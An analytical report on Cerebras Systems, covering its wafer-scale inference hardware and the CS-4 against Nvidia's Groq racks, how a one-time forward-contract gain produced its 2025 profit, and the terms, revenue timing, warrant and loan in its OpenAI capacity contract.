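A model first reads the prompt and builds the KV cache, a stage called *prefill*, and then writes the answer, a stage called *decode*. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the computer can process many of its tokens together and use each weight many times after reading it once. Prefill therefore depends mostly on arithmetic speed, where the WSE-3 has much less of an advantage. A single GPU from Nvidia's new Rubin generation can do more than twice as many operations a second as a WSE-3, though at lower precision.

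An operator can therefore run prefill on GPUs or similar chips and send the cache to Cerebras machines for decode, which is called *disaggregated inference*. SiliconANGLE reported that Cerebras included it on the product roadmap in its April filing. Amazon had already agreed to combine its Trainium chips with Cerebras systems. AMD later announced a similar arrangement with its Helios machines, due on Cerebras's cloud in the second half of 2026.

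Splitting the work lets the wafers focus on the task they do best, but the cache has to travel through their slow external connections. The operator also has to guess how many machines of each type to buy, and Shan and colleagues point out that the right balance keeps changing. Reasoning models increased the amount of writing, and then programming assistants reduced the amount of reading because they can often reuse a cache from an earlier step. A company with only GPUs can use software to switch them between the two stages, while one with specialised machines may have to rebuild part of its data centre.

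Nvidia adopted much the same idea. In December 2025 it made a deal worth about $20 billion for the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, according to ABI Research. Groq's chips also keep the weights in SRAM, but they are ordinary-sized and hold only about 500 MB each. Nvidia puts 256 of them in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, for a total of 128 GB, and connects the rack to its Rubin GPUs. StorageReview reported that the rack was in full production by August 2026.

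The WSE-3's worst weakness is its low external bandwidth. Each of Groq's small chips has about eight times as much as a whole wafer. Groq's software also plans every transfer between chips in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips spend little time waiting for each other. Many chips can therefore work on the same layer at once, while Cerebras's wafers have to work one after another. Nvidia can also leave the KV cache on its GPUs, which have far more memory, and use the Groq chips for the other parts of each layer.

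Burke calculates that a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 2,000 Groq chips but only 23 Cerebras wafers. He argues that the connections between so many Groq chips would bring back the delays the design is meant to avoid.

Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on a Groq 3 LPX system in Nvidia's own data centre, running Google's Gemma 4 31B with inputs of 100,000 tokens. The speed was almost the same with inputs of 10,000. Nvidia described this as four times the speed of the nearest alternative, but that does not show that the system beats Cerebras. Artificial Analysis listed SambaNova, Modular and FriendliAI as the fastest public services for the model in August, and Cerebras was not among them. The test does show that, at least for a fairly small model, Nvidia can now sell speeds that Cerebras's investors might have thought only a wafer could reach.

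Other companies are going further in the same direction. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built a chip for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and runs it at 17,000 tokens a second (Willison, 2026). The model is small and dates from 2024, and the design gives the owner much less freedom to change models than a Cerebras machine does.

### The CS-4

On 18 August 2026, three months after the IPO, Cerebras announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, and said deliveries would begin that quarter. The new processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same number of cores as the WSE-3 and uses the same 5-nanometre process, but runs at twice the clock speed. That doubles its memory bandwidth to 43.2 million GB a second, and Cerebras also doubled the external bandwidth. The company's comparison table shows sixfold improvements because it compares a one-wafer CS-3 with a three-wafer CS-4.

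Cerebras now claims to be "up to 30 times faster" than GPU systems and reports more than 4,400 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120B. At that speed, a 30-fold lead would put GPUs at about 147 tokens a second, but Google's service had reached 423 in that month's independent test, which would make the lead about tenfold. Xie and colleagues find the claim plausible for the largest models, where they estimate about 4,000 tokens a second for a CS-4 and about 100 for Blackwell GPUs under normal load.

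The CS-4's extra speed takes almost twice as much power per wafer. A CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3. Xie and colleagues therefore see at best a slight improvement in performance per watt, while Cerebras claims up to ten times the output per watt, citing internal tests and projections. Both could be right if Cerebras is comparing the machines at very high speeds, where a CS-3 can serve few users. But a data-centre owner is unlikely to get ten times the output per watt in ordinary use.

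Cerebras (2026) also says that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens a second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters, an extrapolation from its own tests. With half-byte weights, such a model would fill about 114 wafers, or 38 racks, not counting the KV cache. At 1,000 tokens a second, each token has to pass through all of them in a thousandth of a second. The CS-3's delay of 5 microseconds between wafers would take more than half of that time. The CS-4 can reduce the delay to 2 microseconds, which makes the target more realistic, but the cost of all those wafers would remain.

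Each wafer still has 44 GB of memory. Cerebras is exploring one design that would attach a second wafer of denser memory directly to the processor, and another that would use light to carry data in and out across the wafer's surface. Xie and colleagues doubt either will be easy, because the company would have to join two whole wafers precisely and keep them together while one gives off tens of kilowatts of heat.

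## Did Cerebras make a profit in 2025?

Cerebras reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025, but it lost $145.9 million running its business. The profit came from a one-time, non-cash gain of $363.3 million, which Cerebras recorded when G42's agreement to buy its shares lapsed. Without that gain, Cerebras would have reported a net loss of $125.5 million.

### Four results for one year

News reports on the April filing disagreed about whether Cerebras made money. Bloomberg Law gave a profit of $87.9 million, while Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* said in its headline that the company "remains unprofitable". Both had read the same accounts correctly. The April version of Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* already contained all four figures being cited, and none changed in May.

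The table starts from the operating loss, the simplest of the four figures, and shows how to reach the other three. The operating loss is revenue minus the cost of providing machines and services and running the company. Net income also includes interest, tax, and gains or losses on financial contracts. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Step | 2025 | 2024 |
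|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −145.9 | −101.4 |
| Interest, dividends and other items | +27.4 | +23.0 |
| Gain or loss on the forward contract | +363.3 | −401.3 |
| Income tax | −7.1 | −1.9 |
| Net income or loss | 237.8 | −481.6 |
| From net income, subtract the preferred shareholders' part | −150.0 | −3.2 |
| Net income or loss attributable to common shareholders | 87.9 | −484.8 |
| From net income again, take out the forward contract | −363.3 | +401.3 |
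| Add back share-based pay | +49.8 | +58.6 |
| Non-GAAP net loss | −75.7 | −21.8 |

Bloomberg Law's figure comes from the calculation of earnings per share. Investors in the private rounds held preferred shares, which would have received part of any dividend. Accounting rules therefore require Cerebras to divide the year's profit between preferred and common shareholders as if the company had paid it all out in dividends. During 2025 it had an average of 91.5 million preferred shares and 53.6 million common ones, so the common shareholders' part was 37% of $237.8 million, or $87.9 million.

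Cerebras has never paid a dividend, and all its preferred shares turned into common shares at the IPO. The $87.9 million figure was of little use to anyone buying in May because it depended on splitting profit between preferred and common shares, and that split was about to end.

The non-GAAP figure excludes the forward contract and share-based pay, the cost of shares and options given to employees. These exclusions made Cerebras's 2025 result $313.6 million worse, although companies' adjusted figures often look better than their official ones. The same definition made the 2024 result far better. Excluding the forward contract makes sense in both years. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, since employees would presumably want more cash if they got no shares, and other shareholders bear the cost by owning less of the company. Excluding only the forward contract, Cerebras lost $125.5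 million in 2025, up from $80.3 million in 2024.

Even the operating loss leaves out some employee pay. Many employees held restricted stock units, which are shares they would receive only if Cerebras listed or someone bought it. Cerebras recorded almost no expense for these in 2025 because it could not yet treat a listing as probable. In May 2026, it calculated that it would have recorded $150.5 million if the IPO had taken place by the end of 2025. Some of that expense would presumably have been for work done before 2025.

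In December 2025, Cerebras also gave G42 the right to buy 1.9 million shares for a cent each. Cerebras valued this right at $152.4 million and will subtract that amount from revenue in later years, possibly until 2031.

### How a promise to sell shares became a loss, then a gain

In May 2024, G42 agreed to buy $335.0 million of new preferred shares from Cerebras at $14.66 each. This was a *forward contract*, an agreement to sell something later at a price fixed now. If the shares rose in value before the sale, Cerebras would have to hand over shares worth more for the same money.

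Suppose a company agrees to sell an investor 100 shares next spring at $10 each, which is what they are worth today. By December the shares are worth $25, so the company owes the investor $2,500 of shares and will receive only $1,000. It records a $1,500 liability and a loss of the same amount. In April the deadline passes without a sale. The company no longer owes the shares, so it removes the liability and records a $1,500 gain. The loss and the gain cancel out over the two years, and neither changes the company's bank balance.

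Companies do not normally record a profit or loss when their own shares change in value. Cerebras explains in the notes to its accounts that this promise was different because holders of the preferred shares could demand their money back in some circumstances it did not fully control, such as a takeover. It therefore had to treat the promise as a debt and revalue it at the end of each reporting period.

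According to Note 12, Cerebras estimated that a preferred share was worth $30.56 at the end of 2024, $15.90 more than G42 had agreed to pay. Across the 22,851,296 shares G42 was due to buy, the difference comes to $363.3 million, the amount of the liability on Cerebras's balance sheet. Another investor with the same kind of contract completed its purchase in September 2024, when Cerebras valued a share at $27.02. This was probably Alpha Wave, because the figures imply a purchase of about $45 million, the amount it had committed. That contract added a paper loss of $37.9 million, bringing the total loss on the two contracts for 2024 to $401.3 million.

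About three-quarters of the loss came between July and September 2024, when Cerebras was preparing to publish its first S-1. Its valuation method factored in the chance of an IPO, so the approaching listing probably explains much of the rise in the estimated share value.

Either side could terminate the contract if the sale had not closed by 15 April 2025. During the CFIUS review, the companies had agreed in principle to replace it with a new contract if G42 went ahead, but they never signed one. Although they did not formally remove G42 from the old agreement until the third quarter, Cerebras concluded that its obligation had ended when the commitment expired on 15 April. It removed the liability on that date and recorded a gain of $363.3 million.

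The gain was not taxable either. At the 21% federal rate, a taxable gain of that size would have added $76.3 million to Cerebras's tax bill, but its income tax expense for the whole year was $7.1 million, on reported pre-tax income of $244.9 million.

If G42 had bought the shares, Cerebras would have received $335.0 million in cash but recorded no such gain. The liability would have been added to the recorded value of the new shares, as the $37.9 million was when the other investor completed its purchase. Without the gain, Cerebras would have reported a loss for 2025 instead of a profit.

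The size of the profit also depended on Cerebras's estimate that the preferred shares, which had no market price, were worth $30.56 each at the end of 2024. If Cerebras had valued them at less than about $20.15, it would have reported a smaller loss for 2024 and a net loss for 2025. The estimate looks reasonable in hindsight, because investors paid $36.23 for new preferred shares nine months later.

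The other shareholders benefited when the contract ended, because Cerebras no longer had to sell shares to G42 for $335 million. Those shares would have been worth about $828 million at the September 2025 price. This gain doesn't show that the company can sell computing at a profit.

### The only profitable quarter

Cerebras reported a profit only in the second quarter of 2025. In the table, gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the machines and services. The other amounts are in millions of dollars.

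| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating loss | Net income or loss | Net loss without the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 99.5 | 41.8% | −28.5 | −23.9 | −23.9 |
| April to June | 103.3 | 31.1% | −57.2 | 309.5 | −53.8 |
| July to September | 135.7 | 40.6% | −26.5 | −22.2 | −22.2 |
| October to December | 171.4 | 41.0% | −33.7 | −25.6 | −25.6 |

The quarter with the $309.5 million profit also had the year's lowest gross margin and largest operating loss. The cost of providing cloud and other services rose from $9.5 million to $24.6 million in three months, while revenue from those services rose by only $3.2 million.

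In the third quarter of 2024, Cerebras reported a net loss of $309.3 million, nearly all of it from the forward contract, but by its own adjusted measure it made a profit of $4.4 million. It had also made an adjusted profit of $2.4 million in the previous quarter. It had no adjusted profit in any quarter of 2025.

### Sales grew, but costs grew more

Revenue rose 76% in 2025, to $510.0 million. Hardware sales rose 69% to $358.4 million, which Cerebras attributes mainly to demand from MBZUAI. Cloud and other services rose 94% to $151.6 million. Year-over-year revenue growth sped up during 2025, from 49% in the first quarter to 110% in the fourth.

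Gross profit rose more slowly than revenue, by 62% to $199.1 million, because gross margin fell from 42.3% to 39.0%. The margin on hardware rose from 35% to about 43%, but the overall margin fell because of the cloud business, where Cerebras was paying for data centres to run its new inference service.

Gross profit rose by $76.3 million, but operating expenses rose by $120.8 million. Most of that increase came from research and development spending, which rose by $85.1 million to $243.3 million, mainly because Cerebras employed more people. Sales and marketing spending more than tripled to $70.6 million. Administrative costs fell by $14.0 million, partly because legal and settlement costs were lower. As a result, the operating loss grew from $101.4 million to $145.9 million.

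As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 35% to 29%. In the fourth quarter, Cerebras's operating loss fell to $33.7 million from $40.3 million a year earlier, even though its revenue more than doubled. This is probably the best evidence in the accounts that the business was becoming more efficient as it grew.

### Where the cash went

Operating cash flow, the cash a company's ordinary business brings in or uses up, fell from $452.0 million in 2024 to minus $10.1 million in 2025. Most of the drop came from the timing of customers' payments.

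Cerebras's largest customers pay for many of their machines in advance. Cerebras records the money as customer deposits, a liability, until it receives purchase orders and delivers the goods. If a customer never places the orders, it can demand back whatever Cerebras has not passed on to suppliers. In 2024, deposits rose by $640.3 million, all of which counted towards that year's cash flow. In 2025, Cerebras delivered machines that customers had paid for earlier, and deposits fell by $285.9 million to $354.5 million. Those deliveries counted as revenue but brought in no new cash.

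The cash flow statement shows that, leaving out timing effects such as changes in deposits, inventories and unpaid bills, operations brought in about $8.5 million in 2024 and $5.6 million in 2025. By that measure, Cerebras roughly broke even in both years. The measure is generous because it includes interest on the company's savings and excludes the cost of share-based pay. It doesn't show a flourishing business in 2024 or a collapse in 2025.

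It also excludes spending on equipment, which rose from $23.4 million to $382.7 million in 2025. Most of this went on systems for Cerebras's own cloud. Only a small part of it appears in the 2025 operating loss, because Cerebras spreads the cost of data-centre computers over three to five years. On that schedule, the 2025 spending alone could add roughly $75 million to $130 million a year to later costs.

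The losses were no immediate threat to Cerebras because investors had put in $1.1 billion during the autumn. At the end of the year it had no debt and $1.34 billion in cash and securities, although it could use $228.7 million of that only to fulfil customers' orders. It received another $2.0 billion in January 2026, half from selling shares and half from OpenAI's loan.

### Was it a turnaround?

Cerebras reported a net profit of $237.8 million in 2025, compared with a net loss of $481.6 million the year before. The forward contract accounts for more than all of that $719.4 million improvement. It added $764.6 million, while everything else combined got $45.2 million worse. The year was therefore not a turnaround, because although Cerebras grew fast, its losses excluding the contract also grew.

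Tom's Hardware called the income statement "misleading" because the profit did not come from the core business. That is a fair warning about the headline number but a little harsh on the company. Accounting rules required Cerebras to record the gain, just as they had required it to record the loss in 2024. Cerebras gives the adjusted loss immediately after the profit in the prospectus summary. It also warns in *Risk Factors* that it has "a history of generating net losses", which had left an accumulated deficit of $905.3 million by the end of 2025.

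Cerebras attributes those losses to investing in growth. In its prospectus, the company says it expects further start-up costs and lower gross profit in the near term as it hurries to add cloud capacity for demand that has already increased. It had signed contracts for $24.6 billion of future revenue, so it had good reason to build quickly.

This explains the spending on equipment better than it explains the operating loss. Cerebras signed the OpenAI contract in December 2025 and earned nothing from it that year, so it made most of the year's spending decisions before signing. The largest increase in its operating expenses was for research and development staff, whom it would need even without OpenAI. Spending ahead of contracted demand is a more convincing explanation for the losses after 2025. Quartz (2026) reported a first-quarter net loss of $14 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras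 Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reported another loss in the third quarter, largely because of share-based pay.

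## What did OpenAI agree to buy?

OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to pay Cerebras for 750 megawatts of inference capacity, which Cerebras must deliver in stages between 2026 and 2028. The contract is worth more than $20 billion, about 39 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. Press reports in January of a $10 billion deal probably described the same contract. Cerebras will receive most of the money after 2027. OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers late or the service fails too often.

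### A firm order and an option

According to the final prospectus, the Master Relationship Agreement (MRA) requires Cerebras to deliver 750 megawatts of computing capacity and OpenAI to buy all of it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) gave the amount as "up to" 750 megawatts.

Each stage, or tranche, has a term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to a total of five. This option is valuable because OpenAI can let the older tranches lapse if better chips have made computing cheap by 2030, or keep them for another year or two if computing is still scarce.

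Cerebras describes the commitment as "take-or-pay", so OpenAI owes the fees on delivered capacity even if it leaves the machines idle. But the fees for each tranche start only when Cerebras delivers it, whereas G42 and MBZUAI paid for many of their machines in advance. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion to get started and will reimburse some data-centre costs, but Cerebras has to finance most of the construction before OpenAI starts paying the fees.

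OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts (1,250 megawatts) for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. At the same price per megawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $33 billion. The two companies have yet to agree on delivery dates.

How Cerebras will deliver the computing capacity is also partly undecided. The companies said in January that Cerebras would host the systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). But Cerebras says in the prospectus that its mix of hardware and cloud revenue will depend on how OpenAI chooses to take the capacity. If OpenAI bought some machines outright, Cerebras would record that revenue on delivery instead of over several years.

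### Did the contract double in size?

The companies did not disclose a price in January, but people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it was worth more than $10 billion. The April filing put it at more than $20 billion, so it looked as if OpenAI had doubled its order.

The computing capacity OpenAI agreed to buy probably did not change between the January announcement and the May prospectus. Both give 750 megawatts, with deliveries through 2028, and Cerebras dates the whole commitment to December 2025.

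The year-end accounts are better evidence. On 31 December 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it had yet to earn. That figure cannot include anything OpenAI added later. Other customers could hardly account for much of it, since Cerebras's total revenue in 2025 was $510 million and G42's large 2024 commitment was for $1.43 billion. OpenAI's commitment must therefore have been around $20 billion or more two weeks before the press reported it as $10 billion.

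The lower figure, "more than $10 billion", is consistent with $20 billion. Any explanation for the difference is a guess, but Bloomberg's sources may have counted only the fees due by the end of 2028, which would come to roughly $9 billion on the schedule below. They may also have left out the data-centre costs that OpenAI reimburses, which Cerebras expects to record as revenue.

OpenAI will pay until at least 2031 for any tranche that Cerebras delivers in 2028. Its spending will therefore be spread over a longer period than Claw Times, a news site, reported. Its account of the April filing said OpenAI would spend more than $20 billion over three years.

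### The price of a megawatt

The table shows three possible values of the contract divided by 750 megawatts, and then by the length of the term. A megawatt-year is one megawatt of capacity for one year. The last row is an upper limit because it counts all of Cerebras's remaining performance obligations as OpenAI's. Prices are in millions of dollars.

| Value of the contract | Per megawatt | Per megawatt-year, three-year terms | Per megawatt-year, four-year terms |
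|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (January reports) | 13.3 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| $20 billion (April filing) | 26.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| $24.6 billion (all signed contracts) | 32.8 | 10.9 | 8.2 |

The middle row is the most realistic, although "more than $20 billion" makes it a minimum.

At $26.7 million a megawatt, Cerebras would earn roughly $670,000 to $830,000 per machine over the full term. The low figure assumes that a megawatt runs about 40 CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each, and the high figure assumes about 32 processors, based on the power use of Cerebras's older Andromeda supercomputer. SemiAnalysis estimated that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost about $450,000. The rest of the revenue has to cover several years of operation, including any electricity and data-centre costs that OpenAI does not reimburse.

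On the same assumptions, 250 megawatts would take 8,000 to 10,000 machines, whose parts would cost $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. Cerebras had $1.34 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, far less than it needed to fulfil the contract, which helps explain why it went public so soon after signing.

The newer CS-4 draws about 43 kilowatts per wafer, so a megawatt would run only about 23 wafers. If the MRA lets Cerebras supply the agreed megawatts with CS-4s, the company could earn the same fee with far fewer wafers, though each would be faster and probably more expensive to build.

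### When the money arrives

Cerebras reportedly expected to earn 15% of its remaining performance obligations over 2026 and 2027, 43% over 2028 and 2029, and the rest later. The table gives these amounts in dollars.

| Period | Share | Amount | Average per year | Yearly average compared with 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.6 times |
| 2028–2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion | $5.3 billion | 10.4 times |
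| 2030 onward | 42% | $10.3 billion | depends on when tranches end | |

Cerebras therefore expected to earn 85% of the total in 2028 or later. Investors who bought shares in May 2026 were paying mostly for machines that Cerebras had not yet built.

Even the first $3.7 billion falls mainly in 2027. 24/7 Wall St. reported that in November 2026 Cerebras forecast core revenue, its own adjusted measure, of $940 million to $960 million for the year. Even on the generous assumption that all of this came from contracts signed before 2026, Cerebras would have to earn about $2.7 billion from those contracts in 2027, nearly three times its forecast for all of 2026.

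Most of the capacity is probably on four-year terms, judging by the revenue schedule. According to Claw Times, Cerebras is to deliver 250 megawatts a year from 2026 through 2028. At a steady pace and a constant price, four-year terms would put 17% of the revenue in the first two years, 46% in the next two and 38% later. Three-year terms would give 22%, 56% and 22%. The reported split of 15%, 43% and 42% is much closer to the four-year pattern, so about $6.7 million is probably a better estimate of the price per megawatt-year than $8.9 million. The reported revenue arrives slightly later than in the four-year pattern, so Cerebras may have planned to deliver more of each year's capacity towards the end of the year.

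### What could undo it

Remaining performance obligations are the amount customers will owe if both sides do what they promised. Accountants do not reduce this amount for the chance that a customer cancels, and the MRA gives OpenAI several ways to cancel.

The first risk is that Cerebras delivers late. It has to deliver each tranche by a set date, in a specified number of data centres, with a minimum capacity at each campus. If it misses the dates, OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement, and Cerebras might also have to repay the $1 billion loan immediately.

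Cerebras depends on other companies to meet those dates. It rents its data centres and buys nearly all its components order by order, with no guaranteed capacity at its suppliers. TSMC has not committed to supply the wafers for the thousands of machines that Cerebras has promised OpenAI on a timetable. If a landlord causes a delay, Cerebras may still be liable to OpenAI, and any penalty the landlord paid might not cover what Cerebras owed.

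The MRA also sets service levels, which in contracts of this kind usually cover how much of the time the system is available. Cerebras may owe credits, refunds or damages for smaller failures. If the failures reach a certain level, OpenAI can end part or all of the contract.

OpenAI might not want to use these rights even if it could, because it signed the contract to get fast computing and cancelling would not provide any. The MRA lets the companies agree to change the delivery terms, so a moderate delay would more likely lead to new dates or a lower price than to cancellation. But OpenAI would be in a stronger bargaining position than Cerebras, especially if it had found another supplier by then.

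OpenAI has no duty to extend any tranche beyond its initial term, even if Cerebras meets all its obligations. The first tranches could expire in 2029 if they have three-year terms, or in 2030 if the terms are four years. Cerebras's data-centre leases generally last longer than its cloud contracts and are hard to terminate, so it could be left paying rent on data centres full of ageing machines.

Cerebras also depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. With all 750 megawatts in service on four-year terms, OpenAI would owe Cerebras about $5 billion a year, and Cerebras is only one of its suppliers. A take-or-pay clause gives Cerebras a legal claim to the money but doesn't ensure that OpenAI will have it. Cerebras warns in the prospectus that OpenAI's ability to buy could change for reasons outside OpenAI's control, and that cloud customers may ask to revise long contracts if their circumstances change.

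Investors were still worried about OpenAI's spending in December 2026. Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that one customer relationship was moving Cerebras's shares more than any technology partnership announced that month. This is evidence of how much the shares depend on OpenAI, not evidence that OpenAI has missed a payment.

### The competitors Cerebras cannot serve

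The MRA also restricts Cerebras from working with certain named competitors of OpenAI or selling them certain products and services. Cerebras warns that such terms may cause it to lose business with leading AI companies and make it harder to find other large customers.

Cerebras does not name the companies in that warning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the obvious candidate because it competes directly with OpenAI and sells a popular programming assistant. It would also be a natural customer, since some of its users already pay extra for speed. If Anthropic is one of them, Cerebras has given up one of the few potential customers that could use hundreds of megawatts of fast inference, and OpenAI has kept a close rival from buying the same speed.

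The restriction does not stop Cerebras from doing business with the largest cloud companies. Amazon signed a term sheet with it in March 2026, and Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported a deal with Microsoft in November. It is less clear whether a barred company could rent Cerebras machines through one of those clouds, which would make a ban on direct sales much less effective.

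The ban may have little effect on Cerebras for the next few years, because the company will struggle to build enough machines for OpenAI alone. It would matter more from about 2029, when the first tranches could expire. If the ban were still in force, Cerebras would have to find new users for that capacity without approaching some of the companies most likely to want it.

### What OpenAI has received so far

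OpenAI said in January that it would use Cerebras's systems to speed up ChatGPT. The prospectus names one OpenAI product, Codex-Spark, a fast model for writing software. By August, SemiAnalysis reported, OpenAI was also running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models, on Cerebras machines, which was a more demanding test of the machines.

Cerebras's chief executive said in November that sales to OpenAI had grown between the second and third quarters of 2026 and that the company expected them to keep growing, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：OpenAI业务* (2026). Sales growth does not show how many megawatts Cerebras had delivered or whether it had met its deadlines.

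Cerebras's third-quarter revenue from cloud and other services was $141.9 million, 24/7 Wall St. reported. That should include OpenAI's fees if Cerebras hosts the machines. Cerebras had also subtracted $36.4 million from its revenue for the cost of customers' warrants. Adding all of that back gives $178.3 million for the quarter, or about $713 million a year. Even if all of it came from OpenAI, it would pay for roughly 107 megawatts at $6.7 million per megawatt-year.

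The real number was probably lower, because cloud and other services had already brought in $49.8 million in the last quarter of 2025, before OpenAI's fees began. If that older business stayed the same size, OpenAI was paying for an average of about 60 megawatts between July and September, assuming three-year terms, or about 80 megawatts, assuming four-year terms.

That is well short of 250 megawatts, but Cerebras may not have been late. The figure is an average over three months, and Cerebras could have scheduled most of the year's deliveries for the autumn. But to have 250 megawatts running by the end of December, it would have to deliver more in the last months of 2026 than in all the months before.

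Cerebras disclosed in May that outages and poor performance had led it to give some customers credits or refunds. It also said that problems at data centres, including late openings, had cost it money in disputes or penalties. It did not say that OpenAI was one of the customers affected.

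## What stake did OpenAI receive, and is the deal circular?

OpenAI received a warrant, a right to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing if certain conditions are met. At the IPO price, those shares would be worth about $6.2 billion. OpenAI, Cerebras's biggest future customer, also lent it about $1.0 billion and could end up owning about an eighth of the company. The deal only partly fits critics' description of such arrangements as circular, because the cash has gone from the customer to the supplier.

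### 33 million shares for $334

Cerebras issued the warrant in December 2025, when the two companies signed the MRA. It lets OpenAI buy up to 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or $334 in total, according to the prospectus. G42 had agreed in 2024 to pay $335 million for about two-thirds as many shares. OpenAI's shares carry no votes while it holds them, but they normally become voting shares when sold.

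OpenAI can buy shares only once they *vest*, meaning that the condition attached to them is met. The table shows the three parts of the warrant, valued at $82.02 a share, Cerebras's estimate for December 2025, and at the IPO price of $185.

| Condition | Shares | Value at $82.02 | Value at $185 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays out its loan to Cerebras | 4,459,337 | $366 million | $825 million | Vested in January 2026 |
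| Cerebras's market value averages above $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5,574,171 | $457 million | $1,031 million | Probably vested by the end of June 2026 |
| Cerebras's agreed delivery dates for computing capacity arrive | 23,411,518 | $1,920 million | $4,331 million | Vests in stages |
| Total | 33,445,026 | $2,743 million | $6,187 million | |

For the $40 billion test, Cerebras' value is the number of shares outstanding multiplied by their average closing price over 30 days, weighted by trading volume. Cerebras had 226.5 million shares outstanding on 17 June, according to its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The average price therefore had to exceed about $177, which was less than IPO investors had paid. At the $115 to $125 that Cerebras first proposed for the IPO, the same shares would have been worth $26 billion to $28 billion. Strong demand for the IPO thus raised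 the price enough within weeks that OpenAI could receive another $1 billion of shares.

OpenAI could also have earned these shares by paying enough fees, so a high share price only brought the date forward. The test is met on the first date the average passes $40 billion, so a later fall does not matter. 24/7 Wall St. reported that by November the shares were trading below the IPO price.

Cerebras's balance sheet suggests that the shares had already vested by then. When a customer's shares vest, Cerebras adds their value to an asset it calls "customer warrants". In the first quarter it added $365.8 million, exactly the value of the 4,459,337 loan shares at $82.02 each. In the second quarter it added about $657 million, judging by the balance sheet that Cerebras (2026) published in August. The 5,574,171 shares tied to market value would account for $457 million of that. The remaining $199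 million would come from a warrant for 1.66 million shares that Cerebras gave G42 in April. That would value those shares at about $120 each, the middle of the price range Cerebras proposed in early May. The figures fit this explanation well but do not prove it.

OpenAI had apparently not bought any shares under its warrant by 17 June. Purchases by G42 and a data-centre landlord account for all 3,682,000 non-voting Cerebras shares outstanding that day. OpenAI has little reason to hurry, since it would give up no dividends by waiting and the warrant lasts until December 2035. If all purchase commitments and payments under the MRA end before then, OpenAI would have five business days to use the warrant.

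The delivery shares make up 70% of the warrant. Some are tied to the 750 megawatts that OpenAI has committed to buy and the rest to the optional 1,250 megawatts, so the whole warrant vests only if OpenAI takes the full 2 gigawatts. OpenAI would then own about 13% of Cerebras, assuming the company issued no other shares. The two parts that have probably vested come to about 4% of the company.

*Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* (Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg) groups OpenAI with two venture capital firms that had backed Cerebras for years, although OpenAI had held its warrant for less than five months.

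### A loan that Cerebras can repay in computing

Cerebras received the $1.0 billion loan in January 2026 at 6% interest and has to repay it by the end of 2032. It can repay in cash or by supplying computing capacity, machines or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in a form other than cash.

If Cerebras supplies $50 million of computing, OpenAI pays no cash and Cerebras's debt falls by $50 million. Cerebras still records revenue for the service, but the cash arrived months earlier, as part of the loan. A year's waived interest on a full $1 billion would be $60 million.

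Cerebras has begun to repay the loan in this way. By 31 March it had made no cash payments, but OpenAI had credited it with $21.6 million. Cerebras's revenue from OpenAI that quarter was less than this, at $17.7 million before subtracting the cost of the warrant, so OpenAI may have paid little or no new cash for the service. By 30 June the balance had fallen to $918 million. Cerebras classed $736 million of that as due within a year, which suggests that a large part of OpenAI's early fees will go towards the loan.

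The arrangement is therefore more like an advance payment than a bank loan. It resembles the deposits G42 and MBZUAI paid for their machines, except that OpenAI also received shares.

Cerebras also accounts for it partly as an advance payment. A customer that pays early usually gets a lower price, and the difference is in effect interest. Cerebras records that interest as an expense and adds the same amount to the revenue it will report when it delivers the computing. The expense was $18.9 million in the first quarter. Non-cash interest in the second quarter was about $19.7 million, or roughly 8% a year on the outstanding balance. The expense and the extra revenue should eventually cancel out in Cerebras's profit, but some of the revenue it reports from OpenAI will be interest that neither company paid in cash.

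The loan terms protect OpenAI fairly well. Cerebras must keep the money in a restricted account until spending it on infrastructure for OpenAI, and OpenAI has first claim on that account. If the MRA ends for any reason other than an uncorrected serious breach by OpenAI, the whole balance can fall due immediately, with interest.

In March, repaying the loan would have taken more than half of Cerebras's $1.7 billion of unrestricted cash, which it needed to build data centres. By the end of June, the IPO had raised its unrestricted cash to $6.7 billion. Cerebras could now afford to repay OpenAI, but if the MRA ended, losing the contract would hurt it far more than repaying the loan.

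### How the warrant lowers reported sales

Accountants treat shares that a company gives to a customer as a price cut. Cerebras therefore subtracts the cost of the warrant from its revenue, and the amount it subtracts is called *contra-revenue*.

For example, if Cerebras bills OpenAI $100 million and assigns $10 million of the warrant's cost to that bill, it reports revenue of $90 million, even if OpenAI pays the full $100 million. Cerebras's own costs do not change. If the service cost $60 million to provide, gross profit falls from $40 million to $30 million, and gross margin falls from 40% to 33%.

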